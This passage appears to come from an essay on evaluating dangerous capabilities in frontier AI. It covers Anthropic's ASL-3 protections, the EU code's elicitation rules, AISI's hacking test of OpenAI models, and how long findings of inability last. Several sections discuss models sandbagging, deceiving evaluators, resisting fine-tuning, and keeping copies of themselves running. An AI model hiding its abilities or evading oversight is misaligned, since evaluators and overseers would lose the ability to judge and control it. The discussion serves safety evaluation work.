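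In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. Before settling the question, it tested its safeguards and security more heavily and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), slowed the release. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections and announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

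### Claude Opus 4

The best-known decision to rest on "cannot be ruled out" is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold, or that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. This put the burden of proof on the claim that a model lacked the capability.

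The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but it had not determined this for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Opus 4 as the first model the company released with these protections.

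Anthropic added classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of information about these weapons. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that stealing a file as large as the weights would take a long time. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions, and kept the option of removing the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

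Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical article, cites an interview in which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. This showed that Opus 4 was closer to the threshold than its predecessors, but not that it had crossed it.

The same decision included a finding of inability. Anthropic's policy also had a higher level of protection than ASL-3, and the company reported that it had ruled out the need for it. That conclusion rested partly on inferring from failed tests that the model lacked more advanced capabilities. We therefore still need to know how reliable such inferences are, despite Anthropic's caution over ASL-3.

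### What the EU code asks

The European Union's AI Act puts obligations on companies that make general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them, but companies may choose another (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later.

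An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter lists model capabilities and model propensities as separate sources of large-scale risk. The law firm BCLP gives examples of capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, and of propensities, such as misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. The lists don't quite follow the usual distinction, since a model may perform unreliably because it lacks skill. But because the code separates the two, a company that shows that its model tends to follow the law has dealt with one source of risk and still has to test whether the model could attack a network.

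The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the code, which requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art. The methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the evaluation. They must also match what likely misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Such methods include giving the model more computing time, better tools and surrounding software, improved prompts and fine-tuning.

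These requirements closely match the weak points in Clymer and colleagues' argument. An evaluator who sends one plain request 300 times, with no tools and no retraining, would not meet them. But a company could meet them and still reach a false conclusion, because they concern the quality of the method, and even state-of-the-art methods can miss a hidden skill. The requirement to minimise deception, rather than rule it out, is realistic because nobody can reliably detect deception.

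### The network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results that tie a finding of inability to a particular date. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

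Designers of practice networks usually plant a route for the attacker to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy and had experts review the security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started without login details on a machine connected to the network. Its goal was to take control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

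| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the computing equipment ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its independent runs, which puts the 95% lower limit on its success rate in this network at about 78%. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

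A mistake in the router's settings made the starting conditions easier than AISI intended. It let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. The network also had no security team watching it, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The runs therefore show what the Astra models could do from a foothold inside a small, unguarded network. Similarly, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, saying that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

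Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that succeeds has at least the skill the task required, and may have much more. AISI applied the same reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. It did not conclude from the zero that the model was incapable, noting that the model might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompts.

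AISI said its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the condition about devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. This support is useful because AISI is a separate organisation and OpenAI didn't design the test. The results are much weaker evidence for the condition about finding unknown flaws in many real systems, since Zero Energy is one simulated network. The setup error also matters, because a critic could reasonably doubt that an attack that begins on the inside counts as end-to-end.

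### How long a finding of inability lasts

OpenAI reported GPT-5.6 Sol's inability on 9 July and released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. The finding about Sol may still be true, and Sol's failures on Zero Energy are consistent with it. Only better elicitation or more training can overturn a finding about one fixed set of weights. But a bank that concluded from the July report that AI models could not yet attack a well-defended network by themselves would have been relying on a claim about the whole field, which held for less than two months.

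AISI misjudged the pace as well. Zero Energy took five months to build, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier network with a planted route, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

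A rough calculation gives the lifetime of an inability finding for the field as a whole. AISI estimates how long a hacking task, measured by the time a human expert would need, the best models can complete with 80% reliability. If that length doubles every d months, and the dangerous task is m times as long as what the best models can do now, then:

time until models can do the task = d × log₂(m)

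If the best models can handle five-hour tasks and a serious break-in would take an expert 40 hours, the break-in is eight times as long, or three doublings away. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. A finding that the models cannot carry out the break-in would last two years on the earlier estimate and about 14 months on the later one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed even the faster projection. The calculation also assumes that length determines difficulty, so it gives at best an order of magnitude.

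Some findings of failure are still current. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra problems that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the problems rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the Elite category. This result could support an argument that a model cannot carry out the most difficult attacks, but the argument would need a date and a plan for repeating the test with each new model. Haigh similarly advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

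### Whether every model then looks dangerous

One objection to this caution is that if evaluators may always explain a failure as sandbagging, and a failed retraining as resistance to training, no result can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that wrote barely coherent essays, would look as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. Such a standard would not help developers decide which models need protecting, and it would make them pay for safeguards on all of them.

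The objection is wrong because evaluators don't have to treat hidden ability as equally likely in every model. Suppose a capable model has a 50% chance of hiding its skill successfully, which is a very pessimistic assumption. If researchers thought a small, old model had a 1% chance of being capable before the test, a clean result lowers that to 0.5%. If they thought a new model had a 60% chance, a clean result lowers it only to 43%. The assumption about sandbagging is the same in both cases, but the result is reassuring for the old model and alarming for the new one because researchers started with different evidence about them.

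Clymer and colleagues respond by requiring a margin of safety. Evaluators test easier versions of the dangerous task and its separate parts, and see how far the model gets. GPT-2 fails at almost all of them, so even a large improvement in prompts or tools after release would leave it far from dangerous. A model could in principle fake failure on the easy versions too, but it would also have to hide the same skills in harmless work such as ordinary programming, where customers have every reason to use them. This margin is harder to fake than a single failed test, but evaluators who judge a model by its apparent size can still go wrong, as the blue team did with Yew.

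Goemans and colleagues add that a model able to defeat fine-tuning would probably need a sudden jump in skill over its predecessors, and that developers can watch for such jumps. This is somewhat reassuring when progress is smooth, but less so after a year in which AISI repeatedly had to raise its forecasts.

Another reply is that unnecessary protections are easier to reverse than the harm from missing ones. Anthropic could remove the extra protections from Opus 4 if they proved unnecessary, but nobody can recall a published model or undo an attack. Unnecessary protections can still do harm. OpenAI reported that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before and could get in the way of harmless users, who could retry a blocked request on a weaker model. It also argued that wide access helps defenders, because GPT-5.6 was better at finding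 and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A company that blocks too much may therefore leave some networks less secure. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers look at a "risk case" alongside each safety case, so that somebody also has to argue, with evidence, that the model is dangerous.

Concluding that the strongest models are dangerous no longer requires suspecting them of hidden abilities. Clymer and colleagues predicted this in 2024, when they rated inability arguments as strong evidence that would stop working as systems became more capable. They reasoned that a system able to do half of the economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous skill, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running. Developers would then have to argue that the system was safe because they could control it, and later because it was trustworthy.

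OpenAI's release of the Astra models fits that prediction, at least for hacking. The company relies on refusals, monitoring, and restricting the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users, and doesn't claim that the models are unable to attack a hardened network. Those measures work only on models that OpenAI runs. Haigh cites AISI's finding that models with published weights trail the leading models by four to six months, and expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.
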